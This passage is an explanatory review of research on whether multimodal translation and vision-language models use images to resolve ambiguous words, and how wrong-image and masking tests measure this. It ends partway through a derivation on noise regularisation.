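# Do Multimodal Models Use Images and Video to Resolve Ambiguous Language?

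## What it means to use an image to resolve an ambiguity

Many sentences have more than one reading, and a picture or video can show which one the speaker means. In "He is holding a bat," the bat may be a piece of sports equipment or a flying mammal. An English reader doesn't have to decide which, but a translator into French does, because French uses *batte* for the equipment and *chauve-souris* for the animal and has no ordinary word for both. A photograph of the man would show which word is right.

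Computer systems can receive the photograph too. Multimodal machine translation systems translate text with the help of an accompanying image or video. Vision-language models are more general. They take images and text as input and produce text, so they can translate a caption, answer a question about a picture or carry out a request that refers to one. For about a decade, researchers have disputed whether such systems use the picture to choose between readings or answer from the words alone. Much of the early evidence comes from translation, where a wrong reading tends to produce a wrong word.

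### Ambiguous sentences that do not need a picture

An ambiguous word makes an image necessary only when the rest of the sentence doesn't settle its meaning. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases and uses them as labels to train a program that decides whether a translation system should process the image. "The speed limit is 30" contains no ambiguity that matters for translation. "He sat on the bank of the river" contains an ambiguous word, but "of the river" rules out the financial institution. In "He is holding a bat", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and nothing else in the sentence shows which.

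The speed-limit and riverbank sentences are text-sufficient, meaning a reader can tell the correct reading from the words alone. The bat sentence is vision-needed because its words allow two or more readings and its image shows which is correct. The label therefore applies to a sentence and its image together. If the photograph cuts off the man's hands, the sentence remains ambiguous, and Wang and colleagues discard such pairs.

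Whether a sentence needs an image also depends on the target language. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a motorcyclist "passing" another vehicle and a train "passing" over water. The German translations use *fährt* for both, while the French ones need *dépasse* for the motorcyclist and *traverse* for the train. German makes the finer distinction for other words. *Vision Matters When It Should* (Li, Ataman and Sennrich, 2021) notes that an English "wall" is a *Wand* inside a building and a *Mauer* outside. Grammar can also force a choice, since an English "baseball player" can be male or female and the usual German nouns mark which. A count of the sentences that need an image therefore applies to only one language pair.

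### What counts as using the image

Suppose a system receives the bat sentence with a photograph of a baseball player and correctly produces *batte*. This is very weak evidence that it used the photograph, because a system that always chose the sports sense, which was more common in its training text, would have produced the same word. The answer a model would give based only on the words and its training is its text prior, and on a single item this may well match the picture. Researchers therefore look for changes in the output, but three kinds of change are easy to confuse.

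Adding an image may change a model's wording merely because it is an extra input, even if it provides no useful information. In a 2016 competition, a University of Sheffield team used image features to re-rank the candidate translations of a text-only system. *A Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation and Crosslingual Image Description* (Specia, Frank and colleagues, 2016) reports that this changed 260 of the 1,000 translations, while the score for similarity to a human translation went from 52.5 to 52.6.

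The output may also change with the content of the image without becoming more correct. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) gives the example of a caption about a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck. The system's translation included a Hawaiian shirt when it was given an unrelated picture and a bald head when it was given the right one. The caption mentions neither, and both translations left out the beads. The translation made with the right picture scored higher, 45.9 against 40.9, though the picture had resolved no ambiguity. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. When they hid random source words during training, the number of translations that differed between the right and the wrong picture rose from 20 to 192 for one model, but the difference in average score stayed close to zero.

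Only a change towards the correct reading is use of the image for disambiguation. This is a counterfactual claim: had the same text come with a picture of the other reading, a different answer would have been correct, and the model would have given it. Let *x* be the sentence, *v*₁ and *v*₂ two images that show its two readings, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ the sets of translations that are correct with each. A model *M* uses the image on this item if

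*M*(*x*, *v*₁) is in *Y*₁ and *M*(*x*, *v*₂) is in *Y*₂.

A model that ignores the image gives the same translation for both images, so it can be right at most once. A model that picks a sense at random each time would still be right both times on a quarter of the items, so the test needs many items. Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2022) used this design to build the CoMMuTE test set in *Tackling Ambiguity with Images*.

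The definition applies only to vision-needed sentences. If "He sat on the bank of the river" is paired with a photograph of a bank branch, the translation should not change. Researchers call an image congruent if it belongs with the text and incongruent if it does not. An incongruent image may be random, such as a picture of two dogs next to the bat sentence, or contradicting, such as a picture of the animal where the original showed the baseball bat. A random image can show that the output depends on the picture, but it doesn't offer the model a second correct answer. The definition also concerns only behaviour. Meeting it shows that a model's answers depended on the image in the right way, but not that the model has grounding, in the sense of a connection between the word "bat" and bats in the world.

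### How an image enters a model

In early multimodal translation systems, a separate network trained to recognise objects first converted the photograph into numbers. Dublin City University's 2017 system, for example, represented each whole image as a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Designers combined the image features with the text in different ways. Some used the image vector to set the starting state of the decoder, the part of the system that produces the translation. Others multiplied it into the target-word vectors. Calixto and Liu (2017), in *Incorporating Global Visual Features into Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, projected the image vector into the space of the source words and added it to the sentence as an extra first word, or as both first and last. Other systems kept a grid of features, one set for each region of the picture, and let the decoder reweigh the regions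 at every word. *A Survey on Multi-modal Machine Translation* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 99 works, describes many more variants.

One of the models in Li and colleagues' experiments shows how easily the picture can drop out. It combines the two inputs as

*H* = *H*text + *λ* ⊙ *H*image,

where *H*text is the encoded sentence, *H*image the image vector, ⊙ multiplication element by element, and *λ* a gate whose values the model learns. If training brings *λ* down to zero, what remains is a text-only translator. When nearly every training sentence is text-sufficient, little in the data pushes the other way.

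In a later system, Futeral and colleagues added features for individual objects and for the whole scene to the sequence of word vectors, then applied one attention mechanism to the full sequence. Current vision-language models commonly work in a similar way. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and converts them into image tokens, which are vectors of the same size as those for pieces of text, and the language model processes both in one sequence. A picture can take up hundreds of tokens or more, so the model receives much more detail than one fused vector would provide. One still has to test whether a given answer depends on that detail.

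### Multi30K and how often its captions need the picture

Most of the early work used one dataset, Multi30K (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016). It contains 31,014 photographs from an existing collection of captioned images, with a professional German translation of one English caption for each. Of these, 29,000 are for training, 1,014 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The translators did not see the pictures, so that the task would be as close as possible to ordinary translation. One caption describes a girl with a phone "gliding slowly down the street". She was on skates, but the German translation says she was floating. The French and Czech translations came later, from people who did see the images.

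In *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description*, Frank, Elliott and Specia (2018) had one professional translator recheck the German translations, this time with the pictures, and correct errors but not style. The translator changed 13.8% of the test sentences, a figure Elliott cites as 13%, and 6.1% of the validation sentences. Some of the changes resolved true ambiguities. For example, children in "football uniforms" had become soccer players in German, but the picture showed American football. Ambiguities of word sense, of gender, and of which noun an adjective belongs to, the three kinds in the analysis, account for only 37% of the test edits. The rest dealt with English captions that were wrong or vague, plain translation mistakes, and overly literal phrasing. So in about 5% of the test sentences, the original translators had got an ambiguity wrong because they didn't have the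 picture.

Futeral and colleagues found lower numbers for English to French. They looked up every noun and verb of the English captions in WordNet, a database of word senses, and judged by hand whether several senses fitted the sentence and the image showed which one was meant. They found 21 such captions in the 2016 test set, 20 in the 2017 test set, and 6 among the 461 in Ambiguous COCO, which the organisers of the 2017 competition had built around verbs with several senses.

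| What the researchers counted | Target language | 2016 test set | 2017 test set | Ambiguous COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for which a translator felt the image was needed (Frank and colleagues) | German | – | 20% | 49% |
| Translations changed after a translator saw the image (Frank and colleagues) | German | 13.8% | – | – |
| Changes that repaired an ambiguity (from Frank and colleagues' categories) | German | about 5% | – | – |
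| Captions with a noun or verb that only the image can settle (Futeral and colleagues) | French | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The gap between 13.8% and 2.1% on the same 1,000 captions arises mostly because the two counts include different things, though the languages also differ. The German figure includes every correction, even those of bad captions and bad translations. The French figure leaves out gender, and a method that starts from English dictionary senses will tend to miss distinctions that only the target language makes. For example, one German edit changed a man's *Mantel* to a *Jacke*, but the English "coat" has the same sense in both cases. The German count may also miss some ambiguities, because a translator who guessed right without the picture left nothing to correct, a possibility Frank and colleagues acknowledge. The 49% figure measures how often translators found the image helpful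 for any reason, with no control group working without it. For disambiguation in the strict sense, 2% to 5% seems a fair estimate for the 2016 test set.

### Scores, and the competitions that raised the doubt

So few sentences need the image that average scores hardly reflect what it contributes. BLEU measures how many short word sequences, usually of one to four words, a translation shares with a human reference translation. METEOR matches single words, including by stem or synonym, and penalises differences in word order. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words. COMET is a neural network that uses the source, the translation and usually a reference to estimate how a human judge would rate the translation. A twelve-word caption with one wrong noun can score well on any of them. To test this for METEOR, Frank and colleagues re-scored the 2016 competition systems against the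 corrected German references, and no system moved by more than 0.2 points or changed rank.

The competitions were shared tasks at the Conference on Machine Translation, where teams from 2016 to 2018 translated the same captions with or without the pictures. In 2016 the best entries were based on phrase-based translation, an older text-only method. Using images to re-rank the output helped marginally at most, and Specia and colleagues called the performance of the truly multimodal systems disappointing. In 2017 three of the nine teams entered both text-only and multimodal versions of their systems, with mixed METEOR results. Human judges, who could see the pictures, gave the University of Le Mans's multimodal German system 77.8 points out of 100 and its text-only counterpart 65.1, but METEOR did not distinguish the two, and there were fewer judgements than the recommended 500 per system. In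 2018 the winning team for German and French attributed its gains mainly to additional text. Barrault, Bougares and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the Third Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation*, added a score for ambiguous words only and thought multimodal versions did better on it, citing Charles University in Prague as an example. But Prague's multimodal system led in German by only 0.84 points on 358 test items, or three words, and it used images only in training, so the test pictures cannot have helped it choose the right sense. For Le Mans, the text-only version did better on ambiguous words in German. Elliott, an organiser of all three competitions, had once told a colleague that the 2017 human ratings were indisputable evidence that images help, but he wrote "I am not sure if I agree with myself any more" in the acknowledgements of his 2018 paper.

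## Giving a translation model the wrong image

The competitions compared systems that used images with systems that didn't, but such systems also differ in other ways. In 2018 Elliott proposed a more direct test, in which the model and the sentence stay the same but the picture is replaced with one that belongs to another sentence, to see whether the translation gets worse.

### Elliott's test

Let *x* be an English caption, *y* its human translation, *v* the congruent image and *v̄* an incongruent one. *E* is any score for which higher is better. A model's image awareness on one caption is

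*a* = *E*(*x*, *y*, *v*) − *E*(*x*, *y*, *v̄*),

and its image awareness on a dataset is the mean of *a* over all the captions. A model that ignores the picture scores zero, because its output is the same both times.

Elliott used two versions of *E*. In one, *E* is the probability that the model assigns to the human translation, which the model is trained to increase. In the other, *E* is the METEOR score of the translation the model produces. The two can give different results, for example when a picture makes the human translation slightly more probable without changing the model's output.

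He applied the test to three systems from the 2017 competition, decinit, trgmul and hierattn, which were all trained on Multi30K but incorporate the image differently. To supply the wrong images, he shuffled the pictures among the 1,014 validation captions, and he repeated this with five different shuffles. Because the wrong pictures came from the same set, a caption about a man in a street could get another photograph of a man in a street, which makes the test somewhat harder to pass.

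Elliott used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether a difference was due to more than chance. The test ranks the differences for single captions by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. This gave one p-value for each of the five shuffles. He combined them with Fisher's method and counted a system as passing if the combined p-value was 0.005 or lower.

| System | How the image enters | METEOR, right images | METEOR, wrong images | Passes on METEOR | Passes on probability |
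|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decinit | Sets the starting state of the decoder | 57.0 | 56.8 | Yes | No |
| trgmul | Multiplies the target-word vectors | 57.3 | 57.3 | No | Yes |
| hierattn | Attention over regions of the picture | 55.0 | 53.3 | Yes | Yes |

Elliott concludes in the paper that two of the three systems benefit from the right image, but writes in the abstract on the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, that one does. Two systems pass on each measure but only hierattn passes on both, so both counts have some basis.

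The lower count seems the better summary, because Fisher's method overstates the evidence. It assumes that the five tests are independent, but they all use the same captions and the same right-image scores. The reported totals imply that the geometric mean of the five p-values for decinit on METEOR is about 0.04, well above Elliott's threshold. For trgmul on probability, the mean is almost exactly at the threshold. For hierattn, it is about one in a million on METEOR and far smaller on probability.

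Even hierattn's result is weak evidence about ambiguity. Its translations were the worst of the three models', and it scored lower with the right images than decinit did with the wrong ones. When hierattn translated the caption "Two cyclists cross the street on a very breezy California day" with the right picture, it added that it was evening, which isn't in the caption. With a wrong picture, it left this out and scored slightly higher, 35.6 against 35.3. Both translations omitted the breezy California day.

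Elliott suggested that attention to specific regions might explain the difference, since the other two systems receive only an average over the whole picture. That is plausible, but hierattn came from a different team than the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attention mechanism. His other explanation was that translating the Multi30K captions rarely requires the picture, and he recommended having translators correct the entire German training set with the images in view.

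### Changing the words instead of the picture

*Understanding the Effect of Textual Adversaries in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott, 2019) repeated the swap on the 2017 test set with the same three designs. Wrong images raised the METEOR score by 0.4 for decinit and 0.2 for trgmul, and lowered it by 2.0 for hierattn, so the earlier pattern held on new captions.

They then did the reverse, keeping the right picture and putting a mistake into the caption. They changed "Two people walking on the beach" by replacing "two" with "four", "beach" with "grass", or "on" with "through", or by swapping "two people" and "the beach". They scored the output against the human translation of the original caption, so a model could still score well if it relied on the picture instead of the faulty word.

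The pictures helped the three multimodal systems repair almost none of the errors in the source sentences. The main evidence is that these systems lost about as many METEOR points as a text-only system, which had no picture to correct anything from. Wrong numbers lowered the three systems' scores by 13.2 to 14.8 points and the text-only system's by 14.6. The losses were 9.4 to 11.2 points compared with 10.4 for wrong nouns, 11.0 to 11.2 compared with 10.5 for swapped noun phrases, and 5.4 to 5.8 compared with 6.3 for wrong prepositions. Given "A city paddles an inflatable canoe" and a photograph of a man in a canoe, hierattn wrote *Eine Stadt paddelt*, "a city paddles".

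That output may not be a failure. The altered sentence is odd but unambiguous, and a human translator might well write *Stadt* too. The experiment tests whether a system follows the picture when it contradicts the words, not whether it can use the picture to choose between two readings that the words allow. Some of the edited sentences were also ungrammatical, and numerals such as "Seventeen" were outside the systems' vocabulary, so part of the loss comes from strange input. Still, both halves of the experiment fit Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott's conclusion that these systems translate mainly from the text.

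### How an average hides the useful images

There is a limit to what either experiment can show, and it comes from the captions. Suppose a share *p* of the sentences in a test set is vision-needed, and the right image raises the score by *d* points on those and by *e* points on the rest. The change in the average is

Δ = *p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *e*.

Suppose 2% of captions need the image, or 20 in a set of 1,000. If a model uses the image correctly on all 20 and gains 20 points on each, with no change on the rest, its average score rises by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. In Elliott's experiment, the wrong-image scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points across shuffles, so a difference of 0.4 would barely stand out.

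The share is somewhat higher in some other data. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand (Correct) Captions* (2025), an automatic judge flagged about 4.5% of a set of Indian-language caption translations as needing corrections that depend on the picture. If the scores for those captions changed by the same 20 points, the average would move by 0.9 points. But the judge's category also covers colours, positions and quantities, so the share of true ambiguities is probably smaller.

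A 20-point difference is also a generous assumption, although a single sentence can change by that much. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B translated "The dummies need to be cleaned" into Chinese using the word for mannequins. When it was also given the picture, it used the word for babies' pacifiers, and the COMET score rose from 57.6 to 98.0. The average gain was much smaller, with COMET rising about 4 points, from 82.8 to 86.9, across the 162 sentences in their test set that need the image to be understood. The gain was 0.3 points on sentences without any ambiguity and 0.1 on sentences whose ambiguity the text resolves.

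Because 47% of the sentences in that test set are vision-needed, the overall gain was still 2.0 points. If only 2% were vision-needed and everything else stayed the same, the overall gain would be about 0.3 points, and less than 0.1 of it would come from those sentences.

When a model scores the same with right and wrong images on a text-sufficient test set, the images made no measurable difference on those sentences. A perfect translator would be expected to get the same result, so it doesn't show that the model is unable to use images. Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott themselves point to retraining experiments in which similar systems used the picture when the caption lacked the relevant word. To learn more from an image swap, one needs sentences for which the picture matters.

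### No image, right image, random image, contradicting image

In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova (2026), of the translation company Welocalize, studied whether translators should give a model the pictures they have available. They had six vision-language models translate sentences from CoMMuTE into French, German, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Each English sentence in CoMMuTE is ambiguous and comes with two pictures, one for each reading. Three of the models have openly available weights (Qwen3-VL-8B, Aya Vision 8B and InternVL3-8B), and three are proprietary (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

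Each model translated each sentence without an image, with the correct image, with a random image and with a contradicting one. For "He finally made it to the bank", where the speaker means a river bank, the correct image shows a river and the contradicting one a financial bank. Each language had 150 to 162 sentence pairs, and the main score was chrF.

Correct images improved all six models' scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points on average, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gaining the most. Random images left four models within about one point of their score without an image and lowered the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.2. This rules out the explanation that any picture improves the output, for instance by making the model treat the sentence as a caption.

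Contradicting images lowered the scores of all six models, mostly in proportion to how much the correct images had raised them. This is harmful for a company that attaches the wrong picture to a sentence, but it's a good sign that the models use images. The contradicting picture is the correct one for the sentence's other reading, so a model that uses images should follow it.

Gemini lost 9.2 points when given a random picture and 6.4 when given a picture of the wrong reading. If the loss came from choosing wrong senses, we would expect the picture of the wrong reading to lower the score more.

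Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova use a second measure to separate the choice of sense from the quality of the rest of the translation. The disambiguation gap is

gap = chrF(translation, correct reference) − chrF(translation, incorrect reference),

where the incorrect reference is the human translation of the other reading. Suppose a French translation of the bank sentence scores 60 against the river version and 50 against the financial version. The gap is +10. If a different picture makes the model switch to *banque*, the two scores trade places and the gap becomes −10. If the picture instead makes the model garble the rest of the sentence, both scores fall by a similar amount and the gap stays roughly where it was.

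Without a helpful picture, a model tends to choose the sense that its text prior makes more likely. That sense is right for one of the two readings and wrong for the other, so the model's average gap should be close to zero. Gemini's gap with random images was also close to zero, so these images didn't systematically bias it towards the wrong sense.

The design of CoMMuTE also supports this. If each reading counts as the correct one in turn, switching between the two senses lowers the score on one reading by about as much as it raises the score on the other. Such switches can't lower the average by 9.2 points, so the drop must come from changes elsewhere in the translations.

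The same reasoning suggests that Gemini did use the relevant pictures. It gained 2.1 points with the correct image and lost 6.4 with the contradicting one, a difference of 8.5 points that depends on which reading the picture shows. The average of the two changes is a loss of about 2 points, which estimates how much any related picture harms the translation of the rest of the sentence, again assuming that both readings count equally.

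Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova don't identify what went wrong with the random images. The output format may have been the problem. The prompt asked for the translation in a structured format, and when a model failed to produce this, the researchers scored its whole reply. Any remark that the picture didn't fit the sentence could then have counted as part of the translation.

Gemini also exposes a weakness of image awareness as a measure. Write *E*(none) for the score without an image. Then

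*E*(right) − *E*(wrong) = [*E*(right) − *E*(none)] + [*E*(none) − *E*(wrong)].

The first bracket is the benefit of the right image, and the second is the harm from the wrong one. Gemini's image awareness with random images is 2.1 + 9.2 = 11.3 points, the highest of the six, although it benefited least from the correct images. Elliott's experiment had no condition without an image, so hierattn's 1.7 points could also come mostly from the harm caused by the wrong image.

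Every result is from a single run, without confidence intervals. The three open models always chose the most probable next word, while the proprietary ones ran with their default settings, which include some randomness. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova advise caution with differences of less than 2 chrF points in a single language. The effects also varied by language. For instance, Gemini's gain from correct images came almost entirely from French. The gains and losses of 5 points or more, averaged over five languages, are unlikely to be noise, but the order of the middle-ranked models could easily change in a second run.

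They also tried a few passages from invented truck-repair documentation, with a figure attached. For a Russian translation by Qwen3-VL-8B, the matching figure raised chrF from 38.7 to 41.8. But the model had only replaced one wrong Russian word for "manifold" (meaning "cuff") with another (meaning "cylinder head").

### Cultural terms

Pictures could also help with words that are tied to a place. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova tested this with 57 sentences for Russian and 44 for Chinese. One example is "This dish is called a beet soup", where the photograph shows borscht and the Russian reference translation uses the Russian word for it.

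The gains from CoMMuTE did not carry over. With the correct image, every model except GPT-4o did slightly worse in Russian, and the Chinese results ranged from a gain of 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to a loss of 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random images lowered the proprietary models' scores more than before, by up to 17.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Russian and 27.1 for Gemini in Chinese, while the open models' scores remained largely stable. With around 50 sentences per language and one run, the small gains and losses could easily be noise, but the large losses are less likely to be.

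The benefit may be weaker partly because these sentences aren't ambiguous in the way the bat sentence is. "Beet soup" has a correct literal translation, but to match the reference, a model must use a more specific word based on the picture.

The sentences come from CaMMT, a larger dataset that Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues describe in *CAMMT* (2025). It contains 5,817 images with captions in English and a regional language, covering 19 languages in 23 regions. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn an existing set of questions and answers about pictures into statements, which native speakers then corrected. The dataset has two English versions for 1,550 items, one that keeps the cultural term (the Mexican *tianguis*) and one that replaces it ("flea market").

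Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, two sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen2.5-VL on CaMMT. When the models translated into English, the right image raised the average chrF++ score, a variant of chrF that also counts words, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. When they translated from English, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +0.7. On CoMMuTE, three of the same models gained between 2.7 and 12.1 BLEU points from images. The scores aren't directly comparable, but smaller average gains would be expected on CaMMT because it includes many captions that a model can translate from the text alone.

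They also repeated the experiment with images drawn at random from other items. Average scores fell below the text-only level for all five models in both translation directions, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. They conclude that the gains come from the content of the images. This holds on average, but there are exceptions. For example, when Gemini 2.0 Flash translated into Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, the right image raised its score from 49.8 to 53.8, and a random image raised it to 53.2.

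When Gemma 3 27B translated out of English, the right image lowered its score by 0.1 points and a random image lowered it by 1.6. Its image awareness is therefore 1.5 points, but none of that comes from the right image improving the score.

Native speakers' judgements were more favourable to using the image. Villa-Cueva and colleagues had them compare translations that three of the models made with and without it. In 85 of 126 combinations of model, region and translation direction, the speakers preferred the translations made with the image more often. For translations into English, when they said they chose a version because it resolved an ambiguous word, they chose the one made with the image 432 times and the text-only one 174 times. This sizeable effect hardly shows up in the chrF++ scores. However, the human comparison had no random-image condition and only one annotator per region.

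The pictures also helped models recover slightly more of the cultural terms that the English sentences had replaced. The share recovered rose from 20% to 23% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, from 32% to 36% for Gemma 3 27B and from 42% to 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Repeats on newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated the random-image test on more recent models, using texts chosen because they need a picture. In *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models translate English sentences into Chinese and used a specially trained language model to judge whether each ambiguous expression was translated correctly. Qwen3.5-27B resolved every ambiguity in 46.5% of the sentences with the correct image, 38.1% without an image and 36.1% with a random image. The figures for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in the same order, were 44.5%, 36.2% and 34.4%.

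This measures correct readings directly, so the gain of about 8 percentage points is better evidence of disambiguation than a higher similarity score. Both models got more than a third of the sentences fully right without an image, which shows how much they can achieve from the text alone. For Qwen3.5-27B, the COMET score was 84.6 both without an image and with a random one, so it did not reflect the two-point fall in accuracy.

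*Beyond Words Alone* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) adds a control group of texts that don't need a picture. Its dataset, Culture-MMT, contains 498 Chinese social media posts for translation into English, in three groups of 166. The control posts are difficult because they use internet slang, which the picture doesn't explain. In the second group, the picture supplies a missing fact. For example, 单反 usually means a type of camera, but next to a photograph of tennis it means a one-handed backhand. Posts in the third group require both the picture and knowledge of slang.

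A language model trained to match human ratings scored the translations from 0 to 3. Across 17 model configurations, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, the right image raised scores by an average of 0.28 points when the translation depended on the picture, 0.20 when it depended on both the picture and slang, and 0.05 when it depended only on slang. Every configuration improved in the first two groups, but five showed no gain or got worse in the slang-only group.

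Gemini 3.1 Pro and three sizes of Qwen3.5 also received random images. The table compares their results with those of the other studies. Each result is the change from the score without an image.

| Test set | Model | Score | Right image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMMuTE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | chrF | +2.1 | −9.2 |
| CaMMT, into English | Gemma 3 27B | chrF++ | +1.1 | −2.7 |
| CaMMT, from English | Gemma 3 27B | chrF++ | −0.1 | −1.6 |
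| VIDA | Qwen3.5-27B | Sentences fully resolved, % | +8.4 | −2.0 |
| VIDA | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Sentences fully resolved, % | +8.3 | −1.8 |
| Culture-MMT, picture needed | Average of four | 0–3 rating | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Culture-MMT, slang only | Average of four | 0–3 rating | +0.03 | −0.07 |

A random image left the average rating almost unchanged in the group that needs the image, while the correct image raised it by 0.3. Neither image helped in the slang group. A general benefit from having an image would have appeared in both groups, so this is strong evidence that the models use the image's content.

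The size of the gains is less certain because of how the posts were chosen. For the groups that need a picture, Li, Qiu and colleagues kept only candidates on which a Gemini model's translation scored at least one point higher with the image than without it. They then had people review the candidates, and rewrote the posts and regenerated the pictures to protect privacy. This selection favours posts on which images help, at least for models similar to that Gemini model. It can't explain why random images fail to help, but the figure of 0.28 is probably higher than what a picture adds to an ordinary post that needs one.

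Neither of these newer studies used contradicting images. They show that the right picture improves translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B and that an unrelated picture doesn't, but they don't show how often either model would switch to the other reading if the picture supported it.

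## Retraining with masked text, noise images or more ambiguous data

Swapping the picture can show that a trained model ignores it, but not why. Researchers considered three explanations for why early translation systems ignored pictures. The training captions may not have required the pictures, the architecture may have passed too little visual information to the decoder, or the image encoder may have missed the details that mattered. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing the data or one part of the model and retraining. The models were tiny by current standards, often with fewer than ten million parameters, and most learned only from the 29,000 training captions of Multi30K.

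### Hiding words in the captions

In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that models had little to gain by learning to use the picture because they could translate almost every training caption from the text alone. They therefore hid words in the English captions, in both the training and test data, and trained new English–French models on the masked captions. One model received only text. Two others, DIRECT and HIER, used attention over a grid of image features, and a fourth, INIT, used one vector for the whole picture to set the starting states of its encoder and decoder.

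With complete captions, the text-only model had a METEOR score of 70.6 and the multimodal models scored 70.7 to 70.9, which isn't a significant difference. The researchers then replaced every colour word with a placeholder. This affected only about 3% of the words, but all three multimodal models now did significantly better than the text-only one. In the 247 test sentences that had lost a colour, the text-only model could only guess from the other words, and it got 32.5% of the colours right. INIT got 36.5% right and the attention models 44.5%.

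In a harsher version, they hid the main noun of every phrase that refers to something visible, about 26% of all words. One caption then read "a young … in … holding a tennis …". The text-only model wrote that this was a young boy in blue with a tennis racket, while a multimodal model correctly wrote that it was a young woman in white. DIRECT gained the most from the pictures, with a METEOR score of 54.7 compared with 50.5 for the text-only model. With the wrong pictures, its score fell by 9.7 points to 45.0, well below the text-only model's. The gains were smaller in German (2.7 points) and Czech (1.7), where wrong pictures lowered the scores by 6.5 and 4.1 points.

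The pictures made up for only a small part of the missing text. A text-only model with complete captions scored 75.9 on the same test set, so hiding the nouns lowered the score by about 25 points, and adding the pictures recovered 4 of them. A photograph shows many things, and without the nouns a model can't identify which of them the caption mentions.

Finally, Caglayan and colleagues hid all but the first few words of each caption. The average caption has 12 words. The table shows DIRECT's score with the right pictures and how far below it three alternatives scored.

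| Words kept | DIRECT, right pictures | DIRECT, wrong pictures at test time | DIRECT, wrong pictures in training and at test time | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | −6.4 | −3.9 | −3.7 |
| 6 | 42.2 | −5.5 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| 12 | 64.5 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 20 | 70.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| All | 70.9 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The fourth column is a control that the researchers call "blinding". They both trained DIRECT from scratch and tested it with pictures that didn't match the captions. Its score stayed within 0.3 points of the text-only model's at every length, so neither the extra parameters nor the mere presence of an image explains the gains. With four words left, a model that has learned to ignore pictures loses 3.9 points, while a model that relies on them loses 6.4 in the swap, when it gets the wrong one. About 2.5 points of the swap penalty therefore come from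 following a misleading picture, and the rest from lacking a useful one.

Ordinary image features from 2016 were enough to convey colours and objects, which counts against the view, common at the time, that the features or the methods of combining them with text were too poor to be useful. But filling in a hidden word is more like writing a caption than resolving an ambiguity, because a blank before "dress" could be any colour, whereas "bat" has two possible meanings. The experiment also changed both the training and test data, so it doesn't show how a model trained on complete captions would handle the rare caption whose meaning depends on the picture.

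### Gates that close

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built a model from which one could read off how much of the image it let through. This is the gated design that Li, Ataman and Sennrich later adopted, in which a gate scales the image vector before the model adds it to the encoded text. The gate depends on both inputs:

Λ = sigmoid(*W* *H*image + *U* *H*text)

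*H*text is the encoded sentence. *H*image is a single vector for the whole photograph, produced by ResNet-50, a standard object-recognition network, and projected to the width of the text vectors. The model learns the matrices *W* and *U*. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and every word has a separate gate for each of its 128 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues averaged the gates over all words and dimensions. On the 2016 test set, the average was 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ for German and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for French. No gate exceeded 10⁻¹⁰ in any of their Multi30K test sets. A second model searched a collection for the five pictures closest to the sentence and passed them through a similar gate. Its averages were between about 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹¹. With gates this close to zero, both models were in practice translating from the text alone.

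In the first model, the average gate value was above 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.48 after the first pass through the data, and then gradually fell towards zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the image features, which came from a trained network, were useful while the text encoder was still random and lost their value as it improved. Because the gate is a sigmoid, the training signal that reaches it is proportional to Λ(1 − Λ), which is almost zero once the gate is closed, so an ambiguous caption late in training could hardly open it again.

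A gate's value shows how much a model uses the image only if the image vector it scales has a normal size. Wu and colleagues point out that in an older retrieval system the image vector was about ten times smaller than the text vector, so even an open gate would have let little through. A gate value of 10⁻²¹ is so small that it shuts out the image at any realistic vector size.

### Noise instead of pictures

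Yet the gated model scored 41.96 BLEU on the German 2016 test set, compared with 41.02 for the same model without images. Since the images contributed nothing at test time, any real gain must have come from their effect on training, which Wu and colleagues explain as regularisation.

A model with millions of parameters can fit the peculiarities of 29,000 short captions instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Regularisation is any change to training that makes this harder. One common method, weight decay, pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Adding random noise has a similar effect, which is easiest to see in a linear model that predicts *y* from inputs *x* with weights *w*. If each input receives independent noise *ε* with mean 0 and variance *σ*², the expected squared error is

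E[(*y* − *w* · (*x* + *ε*))²] = (*y* − *w* · *x*)² + *σ*²‖*w*‖².

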